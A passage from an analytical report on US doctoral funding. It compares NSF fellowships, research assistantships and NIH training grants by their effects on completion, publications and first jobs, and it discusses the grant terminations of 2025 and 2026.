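| First job: postdoc | 47% | 41% | +5.7 (1.8) |
| First job: academic research | 54% | 48% | +4.3 (1.9) |
| First job: tenure-track post | 11% | 11% | −1.0 (1.2) |
| First job: research of any kind | 86% | 87% | −1.2 (1.3) |

The estimated effect on completion is small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percentage points. If the estimate is right, NSF would have to fund about 40 fellowships, at a current cost of $6.4 million, for one more student to finish a doctorate.

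That estimate also seems to leave out many of the students who dropped out. The model controls for whether the student and adviser were of the same gender, so it includes only students whose adviser the researchers had identified, mainly from a database of finished theses. It covers 2,855 of the 3,678 students. Elsewhere in the paper, the completion rate for students with a known adviser works out at about 92%, compared with 85% for the whole sample. If the fellowship keeps some students from leaving, the 2.5-point estimate may be too low. The simple five-point gap includes the missing students, but also any selection bias.

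The fellows' completion rate was 87%, but 82% of the honorable mentions also finished, so most fellows would probably have finished without the award. Without a comparison group, the fellows' rate would be weak evidence of the award's effect. Completion varied more by field than by award, from 77% in engineering to 93% in the life sciences. A comparison group is also needed to judge the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate fellowship (NDSEG), the US Defense Department's portable award for doctoral students. Reviewers pick its winners from strong applicants, so a completion rate of, say, 90% would be compatible with the fellowship having no effect.

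NSF's own evaluation, *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014), compared fellows with honorable mentions and with graduates in national surveys. It used a survey of fellows and honorable mentions to estimate the award's impact with propensity score weighting, a method related to matching that gives more weight to people who resemble the other group. The national comparison helps describe the fellows, but only the comparison with honorable mentions was meant to separate the award's effect from the winners' ability. The survey also covered students' flexibility and choice during graduate school, which can't be learned from publication records.

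Fellows were more likely to take a postdoc or another academic research post as their first job, but no more likely to work in research overall. This suggests that the fellowship changes the kind of research job people take more than whether they stay in research. The shift would be a modest gain for a funder that wants more university researchers, but no gain for one that is equally happy with industry researchers.

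The researchers recorded only each person's first job, which limits what the lack of an effect on tenure-track jobs can show. In most laboratory sciences, a postdoc comes before a faculty post. Only 3% of life scientists and 4% of engineers in the sample went straight into a tenure-track job, compared with 29% of social scientists and psychologists. A fellowship could improve someone's chance of a faculty post several years later without affecting these figures.

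### Publications, citations and co-authors

Graddy-Reed and colleagues' main measure of output is "author-weighted publications", a student's total number of articles divided by the total number of authors on them. A student with four articles, each with four authors, scores 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. A student with eight such articles scores 8 ÷ 32, also 0.25. Among students who have published, a higher score therefore means fewer authors per article, not more articles.

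The averages fit this reading. Life scientists averaged 5.86 articles each and a score of 0.18, which corresponds to five or six authors per article. The fellowship raised the score by 0.029, compared with an overall average of 0.26. That increase could mean that more fellows published, that they started sooner or that they wrote in smaller teams, but not that each fellow produced 0.029 more of an article.

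The plain count, which the researchers give in a footnote, is much easier to interpret. On that measure, the award added about 0.6 articles.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the award | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | +0.615 | 0.094 |
| Articles, conference papers, books and chapters | +0.722 | 0.135 |
| Articles as first author | +0.291 | 0.046 |
| Articles as sole author | +0.071 | 0.017 |
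| Citations per article within five years | +4.5 | 1.1 |
| Number of different co-authors | About +20% | About 4 points |

The 0.6-article lead is an average over the ten years after the award, because the model uses each student's running total in every year. The lead grew with time, and by the end of the decade fellows had published an average of 5.94 articles and honorable mentions 4.63, a difference of 1.3. A funder who checked after three years, when the two groups were only starting to diverge, would therefore miss part of a fellowship's value.

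Fellows were first authors on nearly half of the extra articles. In laboratory sciences, the first author has usually done most of the work, so the increase doesn't seem to come only from fellows appearing on other people's papers. First authorship is weaker evidence in subjects that list authors alphabetically, such as mathematics and economics.

The gain in citations is about 14% of the average of 32 per article. Students who never published count as zero, so a fellowship that helped more people publish would raise this figure even if articles were no better cited. When the researchers excluded the non-publishers and the most prolific students from the model, the gain was 4.2 citations per article, so extra publishers alone can't explain the gain.

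The 20% increase in co-authors comes from a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of students in very large collaborations (one person in the sample had more than 30,000 co-authors). On a plain count, fellows had 1.9 fewer co-authors, but the standard error was 12.5, so the data can't show a difference in either direction. The logarithmic result is a better guide to a typical student's experience.

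Graddy-Reed and colleagues report that the award had no effect on the author-weighted publication score among top performers, whom they define as the most prolific tenth of students in each broad field. Since everyone in that group published a great deal, this result mostly shows that fellows and honorable mentions worked in teams of similar size. Citations per article rose by 7.5, with a standard error of 4.1, which is suggestive but uncertain.

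A second problem is that the researchers identified top performers by what they published over the whole period, including the years after the award. Among fellows, 12% reached the top tenth, compared with 7% of honorable mentions. If the fellowship helped some fellows get there, the study compares them with honorable mentions who got there without it. This comparison can't show whether money would be wasted on the most promising applicants. To find that out, researchers would need to group students by their promise before the award.

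### Working with an adviser

Of the 114 students who answered an open question in Graddy-Reed and colleagues' survey, 63% described benefits, 31% were neutral and 7% described drawbacks, though students with strong views may have been more likely to reply. One fellow wrote that the department didn't support the proposed project and that there was little contact with other fellows. This experience seems to have been unusual, but it reflects a common worry that students who don't depend on a professor's grant will drift away from the professor's research group and miss its training.

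Publication records show a similar pattern. The fellowship raised the chance that a student had published with the adviser by 4.2 percentage points and added 0.17 joint articles. The share of a student's articles written with the adviser did not change, so fellows published more both with their advisers and without them.

The researchers then limited the comparison to advisers who had supervised both a fellow and an honorable mention, which removes many differences between laboratories, such as equipment and the adviser's own productivity. Among these 885 students, the award raised the chance of a joint publication by 7.4 percentage points. The estimated gain in the number of joint articles was again 0.17, but its standard error was 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. Fellows and honorable mentions did not clearly differ in how many years they wrote with their advisers.

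Graddy-Reed and colleagues conclude that the fellowship increases students' interaction with their advisers. Their figures support the narrower claim that it doesn't usually cut students off from their advisers. Co-authorship is only a rough sign of mentoring, and students who publish more tend to have more papers with everyone, including their advisers. A fellow could also receive excellent supervision on a paper that doesn't list the adviser as an author.

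Fellows also took about seven weeks less than comparable honorable mentions to finish the doctorate, measured from its start. The standard error is nearly four weeks, so the true difference may be close to zero, but there is no sign that independence made the doctorate longer.

### How much of this is due to the money

The biggest weakness of the study is that the researchers didn't have NSF's review scores. Review panels had read the applicants' references, grades and research plans, but the researchers couldn't match applicants on any of these. Even within the group that NSF considered strong, fellows were presumably better applicants on average.

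The researchers matched students on earlier publications, but only 7% of the final sample had any. For the other 93%, a match shows only that neither student had published as an undergraduate or soon afterwards. The same problem weakens another check. Before the award, the two groups' publication counts followed nearly identical trends, which normally suggests that a comparison is fair, but here both counts were close to zero because hardly anyone had begun to publish. If the fellows were more talented, they would start to publish more than the other students at about the time the award began, whether or not the money helped.

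Graddy-Reed and colleagues may also have introduced some selection bias into the sample. To keep the two groups distinct, they removed students who received an honorable mention, then applied again and won a fellowship. Removing people who were good enough to win when they reapplied probably weakened the comparison group and made the fellowship look more effective.

None of this means that the effect is zero. Applicants in both groups had passed the same first cut, and many worked in the same departments. The results for students who shared an adviser are also similar to the main results. But the published standard errors cover only chance variation, so the evidence for a modest gain is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure. A small difference in ability could explain part of the publication gap, which took ten years to reach 1.3 articles.

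Even a perfect comparison of the two groups would measure several effects at once. A fellow gains time free from assigned work, the right to take the money elsewhere and a well-known prize. Graddy-Reed and colleagues say that they can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige. This matters to a new funder, who could match the stipend but not the prestige. An honorable mention also has some value on a CV, though, so the estimate includes only the additional prestige of winning, not all of the award's prestige.

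The study also provides little evidence about portability. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared students in the same field at the same graduate school, or under the same adviser. This comparison would mostly miss any benefit that a fellow gained by using the money to enter a stronger department or a better laboratory. Their results are therefore closer to the effect of a fellowship on students who don't use it to move.

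Finally, the researchers assume that students who received honorable mentions were funded by research or teaching assistantships. Their survey supports this, and in an earlier sample of 562 students they found only one with another competitive outside award, from NIH. But universities give their own fellowships to many students, especially the strong ones, and the researchers had no payroll records. As with the F32, the estimates compare the award with a mixture of alternatives, so they can't show whether it was better than a research assistantship in particular.

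### Life scientists and women

The 2021 study followed two others on life scientists, which Graddy-Reed and colleagues summarise. In 2018, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Ross found that the NSF fellowship led to two-thirds of an extra publication ten years later, and that students who had not published before accounted for most of the gain. This is close to the later figure of 0.6 articles across all fields. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both studies compare fellows with honorable mentions from the same programme, so selection could bias both estimates in the same direction.

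In 2019, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Eyer estimated the award's effect separately for male and female life scientists. The award led men to publish more, but the researchers found no evidence of an effect for women. This is a reason to be wary of relying on the average, although a sample too small to detect a modest gain could produce the same result. The later study matched students by gender and controlled for it, but did not report separate effects for men and women, so it does not settle the question. Two-thirds of the students in that sample were men, rising to four-fifths in engineering, so the average result mostly describes men.

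The results are not broken down by field either. For computer science, the most relevant result is the gain of 0.72 in all research outputs, because that count includes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. The gain is still an average across every field NSF supported, for students who applied in 2005 or earlier.

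## Research assistantships: completion, output and first jobs

The NSF studies do not show how fellowships compare with research assistantships specifically. An assistantship ties the student's daily work to the adviser's research, and people disagree about whether that helps the student.

### The adviser's stake in the student

Supporters of assistantships see the doctorate as an apprenticeship. A professor needs results to publish and to renew the grant, and research assistants produce many of those results. The professor loses data, money and time if an assistant runs an experiment badly, and so has a reason to teach the assistant well and check the work often. The student learns how a working project runs, shares authorship with an established scientist and gains a referee who knows their work in detail. This should help the student find a research job.

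In *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues (2020) suggest that professors have more reason to train and manage assistants than students on outside fellowships, and that the independence of fellowship students can make it harder for them to connect with a research group. If so, research assistants should publish more, finish more often and move into research more easily than equally able students with other funding.

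An adviser has less control over a fellow's tasks than over a research assistant's, but still gains from the fellow's papers and pays little or nothing for the fellow's time. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that NSF fellows were slightly more likely to publish with their advisers than students who received honorable mentions. Research assistants differ more from teaching assistants, whose paid hours add nothing to the adviser's research.

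The adviser's dependence on the student can also work against the student. An adviser gains from teaching a skill only if the student will use it on the grant. A student who can already run a standard laboratory test produces useful data every day, while teaching her to design a study or write a grant proposal takes the adviser's time and may mainly benefit her next employer. The temptation to keep her on the test grows towards the end of the doctorate, when she is most productive and a replacement would need months of training. The adviser may then gain if she graduates late, though the delay costs her a year of salary.

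NIH's rules do little to discourage this. *The Price of Mentoring* (2019), from the American pharmacology society ASPET, points out that reviewers of training grants look at the programme's training record, past trainees' success and the faculty's mentoring experience. Reviewers of research grants look almost entirely at the science, so a professor who trains students poorly but gets good results can keep winning grants. The Scientist's *Separate Training from Research Budgets* calls doctoral and postdoctoral training increasingly exploitative, though its details are mostly about postdocs. Both are opinion articles, so they are better evidence of concern about this behaviour than of how common it is.

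### Research jobs after a biomedical doctorate

The main evidence in favour of assistantships comes from *Training the scientific workforce* (Blume-Kohout and Adhikari, 2016). It responded to the NIH's *Biomedical Research Workforce Working Group Report* (2012), in which a taskforce recommended moving graduate students from research assistantships to traineeships and fellowships. The paper used surveys of US biomedical departments and of their new doctoral graduates to examine what such a shift might do.

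Researchers found that when a programme gained NIH traineeships and fellowships, its total graduate enrolment rose, particularly among women. The awards brought in additional students as well as funding some who would have enrolled anyway. One likely reason is that an award to an existing student frees money on a professor's grant, which can then pay for another student.

However, Kinoshita and colleagues also found that graduates who had been mainly research assistants were more likely to take research-focused jobs in the United States than graduates who had been mainly trainees or fellows. The gap between assistants and fellows was 4.6 to 11 percentage points. If the gap is causal, one more graduate would take such a job for every 9 to 22 funded through assistantships instead of fellowships.

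A simple comparison could not establish that, because professors hire students they expect to be good at research, and students who have lost interest in research may avoid laboratory jobs. Foreign students can't hold NIH fellowships or traineeships, so they are concentrated on assistantships, and visa rules may affect which jobs they take. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari therefore used instrumental variables.

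The credibility of such an estimate depends on the instrument. The amount of NIH grant money in each department, for example, would be a risky choice. Departments with more grant money can offer more assistantships, so it would affect how students are funded, as an instrument must. But these departments also tend to have better equipment, better-known professors and more contacts with employers. These advantages could help graduates get research jobs however their studies were funded, and the estimated effect of assistantships would wrongly include that help. A national rule change that altered the mix of awards but did not otherwise affect departments would be a safer instrument.

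Surveys of departments and graduates have no measure comparable to the F32's review scores. The biomedical result is therefore more informative than a raw correlation, but it is much weaker evidence than randomly allocated funding would provide.

It also covers only people who finished the doctorate. If fellowships bring in or retain some students who are less set on research, the share of fellows who become researchers will fall, even if the award changes nobody's career plans and the total number of researchers rises.

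Blume-Kohout and Adhikari warn that the taskforce's proposal could reduce participation in the scientific workforce. The outcome depends on whether fellowships produce enough additional graduates to offset fellows' lower rate of research employment. Their estimates imply a loss of roughly 5 to 11 researchers for every 100 future graduates a programme moves from assistantships to fellowships. If 60% of any additional graduates went into research, the programme would need about 8 to 18 more graduates to make up the loss.

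### Why the NSF results look better for fellows

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that NSF fellows published more than students who received honorable mentions and were slightly more likely to finish their doctorates. The apparent conflict with the biomedical results disappears when the two comparisons are viewed side by side.

| | NSF fellowship study | Biomedical study |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Fellows and honorable mentions in all NSF fields, 1995–2005 competitions | New graduates of US biomedical programmes |
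| Support of interest | One portable three-year award | Fellowships and traineeships that were the main support |
| Compared with | Strong students on mixed support | Students who were mainly research assistants |
| Method | Matching | Instrumental variables |
| Main outcomes | Completion, publications, first job | Research-focused job in the US |
| Fellows' chance of a research job | 1.2 points lower (standard error 1.3) | 4.6 to 11 points lower |

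The two studies' estimates point in the same direction on the one outcome that both measured. The 95% confidence interval for the NSF fellowship's effect on research jobs runs from a loss of nearly 4 points to a gain of just over 1. The estimates therefore differ mainly in the size of any loss.

Part of that difference could come from how much the students' funding differed, since NSF fellows usually spend some years on an assistantship too. If replacing assistantships with fellowships for a whole doctorate lowered the chance of a research job by 4.6 points, replacing half of the assistantship years might lower it by 2.3 points, which is easily consistent with the NSF results. Halving an 11-point drop gives 5.5 points, which is not consistent with them. This is only a rough guide, because students in the biomedical study also had mixed support.

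The students also differed. NSF picks fellows with outstanding applications, whom many professors would be glad to supervise, while the fellows and trainees in biomedical programmes are a broader group. Kinoshita and colleagues note that universities use fellowships to recruit women and students from underrepresented minorities, who often face extra obstacles in the job market. Those obstacles could explain some of the apparent disadvantage of fellowships if the instrument did not fully correct for them.

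Findings also depend on how a research job is defined. NSF fellows were more likely than applicants who received honorable mentions to go into postdocs, which Graddy-Reed and colleagues counted as research. If only permanent research and development jobs were counted, those postdocs would appear to have left research.

### Finishing the degree

Ehrenberg and Mavros (1995) conducted the longest-running comparison of doctoral completion by funding type, *Do Doctoral Students' Financial Support Patterns Affect Their Times-To-Degree and Completion Probabilities?*. They followed everyone who entered doctoral programmes in four fields at one major university over 25 years, including the students who left.

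They used a competing-risks model, in which a student finishes, leaves or continues in each period of the doctorate. The model estimates how the chances of finishing and leaving vary with the student's funding, holding constant other characteristics, including measures of ability.

Students with fellowships or research assistantships finished more often, and sooner, than students who taught, had only a tuition waiver or paid their own way. Funding affected whether students finished much more than how long they took. A small change in the yearly dropout rate can produce this pattern. If 10% of students leave each year, 59% remain after five years, compared with 77% if 5% leave each year. Those who finish may take about the same time in either case.

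These are correlations, even with ability held constant. Departments offer fellowships to the applicants they most want, for reasons beyond grades and test scores. Professors hire students who are already making progress as research assistants. A student who struggles in a laboratory may return to teaching, so poor progress can lead to a teaching post as well as result from one.

The timing of support can also bias comparisons. In a hypothetical department, all 100 new students teach for two years. Twenty leave during that time, the other 80 become research assistants, and 72 of those finish. Classifying the students by their last type of support would show that 90% of research assistants finished and no teaching assistants did, even if funding had no effect. A model that compares students at the same stage can avoid this mistake, but only if it uses each student's funding in each period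 and accounts for how students moved between posts.

Even if the differences were entirely causal, they would be stronger evidence for the value of research time than for the value of assistantships, because fellows and research assistants both did well and both can spend most of their working week on research. The results don't give a funder a clear reason to prefer either type of funding.

These findings count against the most pessimistic view of assistantships, that professors routinely keep assistants for years longer than necessary. If they did, assistants would be unlikely to finish sooner than students who had to teach. The NSF comparison also suggests that long delays are unlikely, since fellows finished only a few weeks sooner than students who received honorable mentions. But many NSF fellows would have moved to an assistantship by the end of the doctorate, when an adviser has most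 reason to hold on to a student, so both groups could have faced the same delay.

Over ten years from 1991, the Mellon Foundation's Graduate Education Initiative gave more than $80 million to 51 departments at 10 universities, mainly in the humanities. In *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education*, Groen, Jakubson and colleagues (2006) compared students in these departments with students in departments outside the initiative. Dropout fell, completion rose and students finished sooner, but the changes were modest given average spending of about $1.6 million per department.

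The control departments make this stronger evidence than a comparison of individual students with different funding. But the researchers attribute the gains to smaller entering classes and stronger students as well as better financial support. Research assistantships are also rare in the humanities, so the initiative can't show whether they work better than fellowships. It does suggest that funders should doubt any promise that changing financial support alone will transform completion rates.

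### Publications as a sign of training

Kinoshita and colleagues cite earlier research which found that research assistants publish more than teaching assistants. This is another correlation, and an unsurprising one, because a research assistant who works 20 hours a week on a grant for 40 weeks a year does 800 hours of research that a teaching assistant would have to fit in on top of teaching. The comparison can't show that an assistantship produces more papers than a fellowship, because a fellow also has those hours free for research.

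*Chasing unicorns*, an essay from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, questions whether a trainee's published output reflects the quality of the training. A student listed on many of a laboratory's papers may be less ready to run a project than one who designed and led a single study.

Better evidence that working in a research laboratory can change someone's career comes from physicians rather than doctoral students. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied to NIH's Associate Training Programs during the Vietnam War. Those who trained in NIH laboratories were about twice as likely to choose research-focused posts as similar applicants who did not.

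This supports the claim that time in a good laboratory matters, but it is weak evidence for favoring assistantships over fellowships. Most of the physicians would otherwise have treated patients, while a doctoral student on a fellowship still does research under a supervisor. The researchers also relied on matching, so unrecorded differences in enthusiasm for research could explain part of the gap.

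### Graduates without a job offer

Kinoshita and colleagues used the national survey of new doctorates to find out who was still looking for work at graduation and had no specific prospects. They covered US citizens and permanent residents who graduated between 1977 and 2016, and grouped computer scientists with engineers.

Each percentage in the table is the share of graduates without an offer. The number in brackets is the odds ratio compared with research assistants, after controls for gender, race, family, age, parents' education, time to degree, university and graduation year.

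| Main support | Biology | Engineering and computer science | Physical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | 15.7% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Fellowship | 16.4% (0.89) | 15.8% (0.82) | 13.6% (0.77) |
| Teaching assistantship | 22.6% (1.48) | 23.7% (1.30) | 23.2% (1.42) |
| Own money | 17.1% (1.11) | 16.8% (0.91) | 16.3% (0.91) |
| Employer | 12.3% (0.42) | 5.0% (0.23) | 3.8% (0.13) |

Kinoshita and colleagues describe teaching assistants as 48% more likely than otherwise similar research assistants to have no offer, but 48% is the increase in the odds, not the probability. Among research assistants in biology, 15.7% had no offer, which gives odds of 0.19. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.48 gives odds of 0.28, or a probability of about 21.6%. An otherwise similar teaching assistant was therefore about 6 percentage points, or about 38%, more likely to have no offer.

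The same calculation puts fellows' chance of having no offer about 1.5 percentage points below that of research assistants in biology, and about 3 points below in the other two groups of fields. Teaching assistants did clearly worse than both. As with completion, fellows and research assistants, whose support leaves time for research, differed less from each other than from teaching assistants.

In biology, fellows were slightly more likely than research assistants to have no offer in the raw figures, but slightly less likely after adjustment for the controls. Women made up 49% of the fellows and 42% of the research assistants, and women in every funding category were more likely than men to have no offer. Among women, 19.3% of fellows and 18.3% of research assistants had no offer, compared with 13.6% and 13.8% among men. The adjusted average advantage for fellows is small enough that it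 may not apply to everyone.

These results are consistent with the higher rate of research employment among biomedical research assistants, because a job offer can be for work outside research, such as sales or consulting. A fellowship could make it easier to find a job while making a research job less likely.

The job-offer results are correlations too. The controls don't include grades, publications or career plans, and the survey leaves out people who quit. Controlling for time to degree also removes from the estimates any benefit an award has because it helps students finish sooner. Employer funding probably shows an advantage because many of those students already had a job to return to.

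Students who graduate without a job offer often find work later. In a follow-up survey of nearly 20,000 graduates, 8.9% of those who had been looking without an offer were not working within the next three years, compared with 4.1% of the rest.

Relying on graduates' own reports of their funding poses a further problem. NCSES's *Reporting research assistantship among the matched cases* links the national survey to university records of payments from research grants. Of 14,969 graduates who had received such payments, only 72.8% said they had held a research assistantship. The share was only slightly higher, at 74.3%, among those whose last payment came within a year of graduation.

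Some of the missing quarter may have had small hourly jobs that they didn't consider assistantships, and others probably called the same money a fellowship. That would blur the comparison between the two groups, and could distort it if strong students are more likely to call their support a fellowship.

### When a grant lapses

A research assistant's pay depends on a grant that the student did not apply for and can't renew. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) measures the effects of a temporary loss of funding. It covers R01 grants that NIH eventually renewed, and compares laboratories that went at least 30 days without the grant with laboratories where the money continued. About 20% of renewed grants had such a gap, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

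The researchers used payment records from 33 universities to identify everyone working in each laboratory during the year before the grant expired. They linked these people to tax and employment records to see who was earning money in the United States, and to the census to help determine who was still in the country.

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made trainees 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no US job. About 70% of those additional people appeared to have left the country. The researchers found no such effect in laboratories with several R01s. Professors they interviewed said that a second grant lets them move staff from one budget to another. With only one grant, they have little to cut besides staff. In a related sample, the typical laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on outside suppliers.

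There are good reasons to think the gaps caused at least some of these departures. Delays often begin outside the laboratory, for example when Congress passes the budget late. The laboratories with gaps were about the same size as the others and had published more papers a year (12.4 compared with 9.1). Resubmitted applications are more likely to face a gap, so the researchers compared grants with the same number of resubmissions. They could not make the two groups identical, but weak laboratories are not an obvious explanation for the results.

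Gaps longer than 90 days did not have stronger effects, which suggests that missed pay was not the only cause. People often have to decide whether to leave before anyone knows how long the gap will be. One professor described a union contract that required six months' warning to staff if the next grant was not secure. A laboratory can therefore lose someone even when the money arrives on time. The comparison leaves out much of this harm because people in the laboratories without gaps faced the same uncertainty.

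The estimate of 6.1 points covers both graduate students and postdocs. It may be too high for students alone, because universities often promise to support doctoral students and can move them to teaching posts when a grant runs out. The researchers note that this protection may be weaker in the later years of a doctorate. Some professors also timed their hiring so that students and postdocs would be due to leave at about the time a grant expired.

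Tax records could exaggerate the effect on students as well. Universities usually don't report fellowship stipends as wages, so a student who moved from an assistantship to a fellowship might appear to have no job. That wouldn't explain why so many people also disappeared from the census.

For many doctoral students, a gap between grants is more likely to lead to an unplanned year of teaching, which keeps them in the programme but leaves less time for the thesis. A university could prevent this with bridge funding, which covers the gap. But the professors in the study expected such funding to be too small to save jobs, and one grants administrator said that universities were more willing to pay for one-off purchases such as equipment.

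### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

When NIH renews a lapsed grant, payments eventually resume. In 2025 the federal government began ending grants before their terms were up, and it put many others on hold during disputes with individual universities. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* describes how the administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard. Courts restored hundreds of grants at other universities, but the interruptions had already slowed research, and many universities had responded by freezing hiring and laying people off.

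NIH also issued fewer grants in 2025, 12,588 compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The number of R01s fell by 24%. Kim (2026) reports in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* that NIH's total budget makes it look as if little has changed. Forward funding, which NSF fellowships also use, lets an agency spend the same amount on fewer grants, so NIH's budget is a poor guide to how many professors can hire a student.

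A laboratory can lose most of its staff when a grant is terminated. The Harvard computational biologist Sean Eddy had more than a dozen people working for him when NIH cancelled his grant in 2025. Over the following year he had to let almost all of them go, and he helped them look for jobs elsewhere, according to Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026). In early 2026 Congress restored much of the science funding that the Trump administration had tried to cut, but advocates complained that the money was reaching researchers too slowly.

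Delays can have similar effects without a formal cancellation. In *Panicking scientists, canceled experiments*, Parameswaran (2026), a research dean at Michigan State University, describes a junior professor who waited nearly a year for decisions on NIH proposals. Without a grant, the professor could not run experiments or pay and train students. These accounts show how the damage spreads through a laboratory, but not how many doctoral students left or had to change their thesis.

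Many biomedical programmes admit students before they have chosen an adviser, then expect a professor's grant to take over their pay. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) surveyed the directors of 50 programmes and found that placing new students in laboratories was a major concern. An opinion article, The Scientist's *NIH Leadership Is Failing Early Career Researchers*, describes similar difficulties and notes that some universities withdrew offers of admission.

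Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How academia is dealing with federal cuts to scientific research*, reports that new graduate enrolments at MIT fell by almost 20%, and that professors at Harvard were turning away students who wanted to join their laboratories. Lost grants may not explain all of the fall at MIT, because the university also faced a new tax on its endowment returns. But professors who are unsure of their next grant may decide not to take a student. Studies of existing laboratory staff can't measure this effect, because those students never appear in the laboratory's records.

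It is too early to know how the terminations will affect completion rates or careers, since most students who started in 2025 are years from finishing. A fellowship would let some of them join a laboratory that could not afford another assistant, but it would not keep the laboratory open or pay for its equipment. The supply of federal fellowships is also unpredictable.

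## Training grants: money given to a programme

When a professor's research grant lapses, a student employed on it depends on the department to find other money. Before NIH awards a training grant, a senior university leader must sign a letter that covers, among other commitments, how trainees could continue if their mentors temporarily lost funding. The Parent T32, NIH's general call for training grant applications, lists this and the other conditions.

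### From application to appointment

In a T32 application, the programme director sets measurable training goals and explains how the grant would improve on what the university already offers. NIH doesn't allow programmes to use the money solely to pay students while they do research.

The director also describes the professors who would supervise trainees, who should have recent publications and research funding in the programme's field. NIH expects all of them to take formal mentoring training and refreshers, covering subjects such as agreeing on expectations and helping students become independent. The programme must monitor how well each mentor suits the student and have a plan for removing professors whose mentoring remains unacceptable. Removal protects future trainees, but the professor can still hire other students on a research grant.

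Reviewers also consider past results, so the application includes tables of former trainees' publications, completion rates, time to degree and later jobs. A new programme gives figures for recent graduates who had similar training. Reviewers score the training plan, the director, the mentors, the trainees and the training record separately, then give an overall score. They usually discuss only the stronger half of applications. NIH then chooses which of the recommended programmes to fund according to merit, its budget and its priorities.

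The programme has to consider more than grades, test scores and the reputation of an applicant's previous university when it chooses trainees. Appointments normally run for 12 months at a time and should go to students who plan to stay in the programme for at least two years, even if another source pays for part of that time.

Trainees train in research full time, usually 40 hours a week. The programme must give them at least eight hours of teaching in research ethics, some of it in person. It must also teach rigorous research design and relevant data skills, and offer career activities such as internships or job shadowing. Many biomedical programmes have students rotate through several laboratories before they choose an adviser, but the Parent T32 doesn't require rotations.

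### Renewal as a lever over departments

A T32 lasts up to five years, after which the programme can apply to renew it. Reviewers then check whether the programme met its goals and acted on trainees' feedback. If the programme never introduced something it promised in its last application, such as mentor training, the director has to justify this. The director also has to show that the programme has published figures on its graduates' careers.

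A fellowship gives the funder no comparable influence. NSF can stop paying a fellow who makes poor progress, but it can't use the award to make the department improve its courses or replace a bad mentor. NSF's relationship is with one student and lasts only as long as the fellowship.

Training grants give a funder influence over programmes only if programmes believe they could lose the money, and some do lose it. The NIH report *The Early Career Progress of NRSA Predoctoral Trainees and Fellows* (Pion, 2001) studied people whose doctorates were supported by NIH's National Research Service Awards (NRSA), which include the T32 and the F31. One chapter, *The NRSA Study and Comparison Groups*, looks at behavioural science trainees who had only 9 to 12 months of support. About three-quarters had been on grants from the National Institute of Mental Health, and only 15% of those grants were still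 active in 1997. But the institute may have ended the others because its priorities or budget changed, so this is weak evidence that departments lose grants because of poor training.

Reviewers also depend heavily on what programmes report about themselves. Most programmes are small, and if one takes five trainees a year, a single student leaving lowers that year's completion rate by 20 percentage points. This makes it hard for reviewers to tell whether a low rate reflects a poor programme or bad luck. They may also hesitate to recommend against renewal when much of the harm would fall on the students.

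### Terms and changes in 2025 and 2026

The stipend for a doctoral trainee is $29,364 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026). NIH also pays 60% of tuition, up to $16,000, and $4,750 for training expenses, including health insurance. It adds 8% of most of these costs, excluding tuition, for the university's overheads. A place therefore costs NIH at most about $52,800 a year before travel, almost the same as NSF pays for a fellow. But the student's stipend is $7,636 lower than NSF's unless the university tops it up.

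NIH will pay considerably more for a student on a research grant than for one on a training grant, up to $63,480 a year for the whole compensation package. The overhead rate on research grants is also usually much higher than the 8% on training grants. A university that moves a student from an assistantship to a traineeship may therefore have to add money of its own.

Recent changes show how a funder can use the conditions of a training grant to influence many departments at once. For applications due from January 2025, NIH spelled out what it expects of mentor training and simplified the data tables. It also made the teaching of research ethics count towards the overall score, as NIGMS's *NRSA Institutional Research Training Grant Parent T32 2024 Technical Webinar* (2025) explains. (NIGMS, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, has traditionally been NIH's largest funder of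 doctoral trainees.)

A funder can use training grants to push departments in whatever direction it currently prefers. In March 2025 NIH dropped the requirement for a plan to recruit a diverse group of trainees, and removed the rows on underrepresented minorities from the data tables. According to UCLA CTSI's *March 2025 Update* (2025), the new instructions appeared without warning. Programmes that had built recruitment around the old requirement had to rewrite their applications for the May deadline.

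By July 2026 NIH had moved the review of all training grants to its Center for Scientific Review. Previously, the institute that would fund a grant normally organised its review. The new panels group applications by subject and type of award, which NIH (2026) says will make reviews more consistent.

A larger reorganisation starts with applications due in January 2027. NIGMS will merge its 12 areas of basic doctoral training into eight and allow each university one award per area. Existing grants will run to the end of their terms, but a university with two grants in areas that are merging will have to combine them or give one up. One area requires trainees to spend two or three months at a biotechnology firm. Another is only for universities that hold none of the other awards, which should spread training grants beyond the institutions that already have several. NIH announced the changes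 on 29 July (Neely, 2026, *NIH Announces Updates Across Training and Career Development Programs*).

### What became of doctoral trainees

Pion's study covers people who finished a doctorate between 1981 and 1992 after at least nine months of NRSA support. About 12,000 were in the biomedical sciences and 2,400 in the behavioural sciences. About 93% had received support only as trainees, so the results mostly concern training grants, though they include some fellows.

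She compared them with two groups of graduates who had no such support, one from departments that held NIH training grants and one from departments that didn't. The table gives the biomedical results from NIH's *Summary and Conclusions*, the report's final chapter.

| Outcome | Trainees and fellows | Others, departments with training grants | Others, departments without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to complete the doctorate | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
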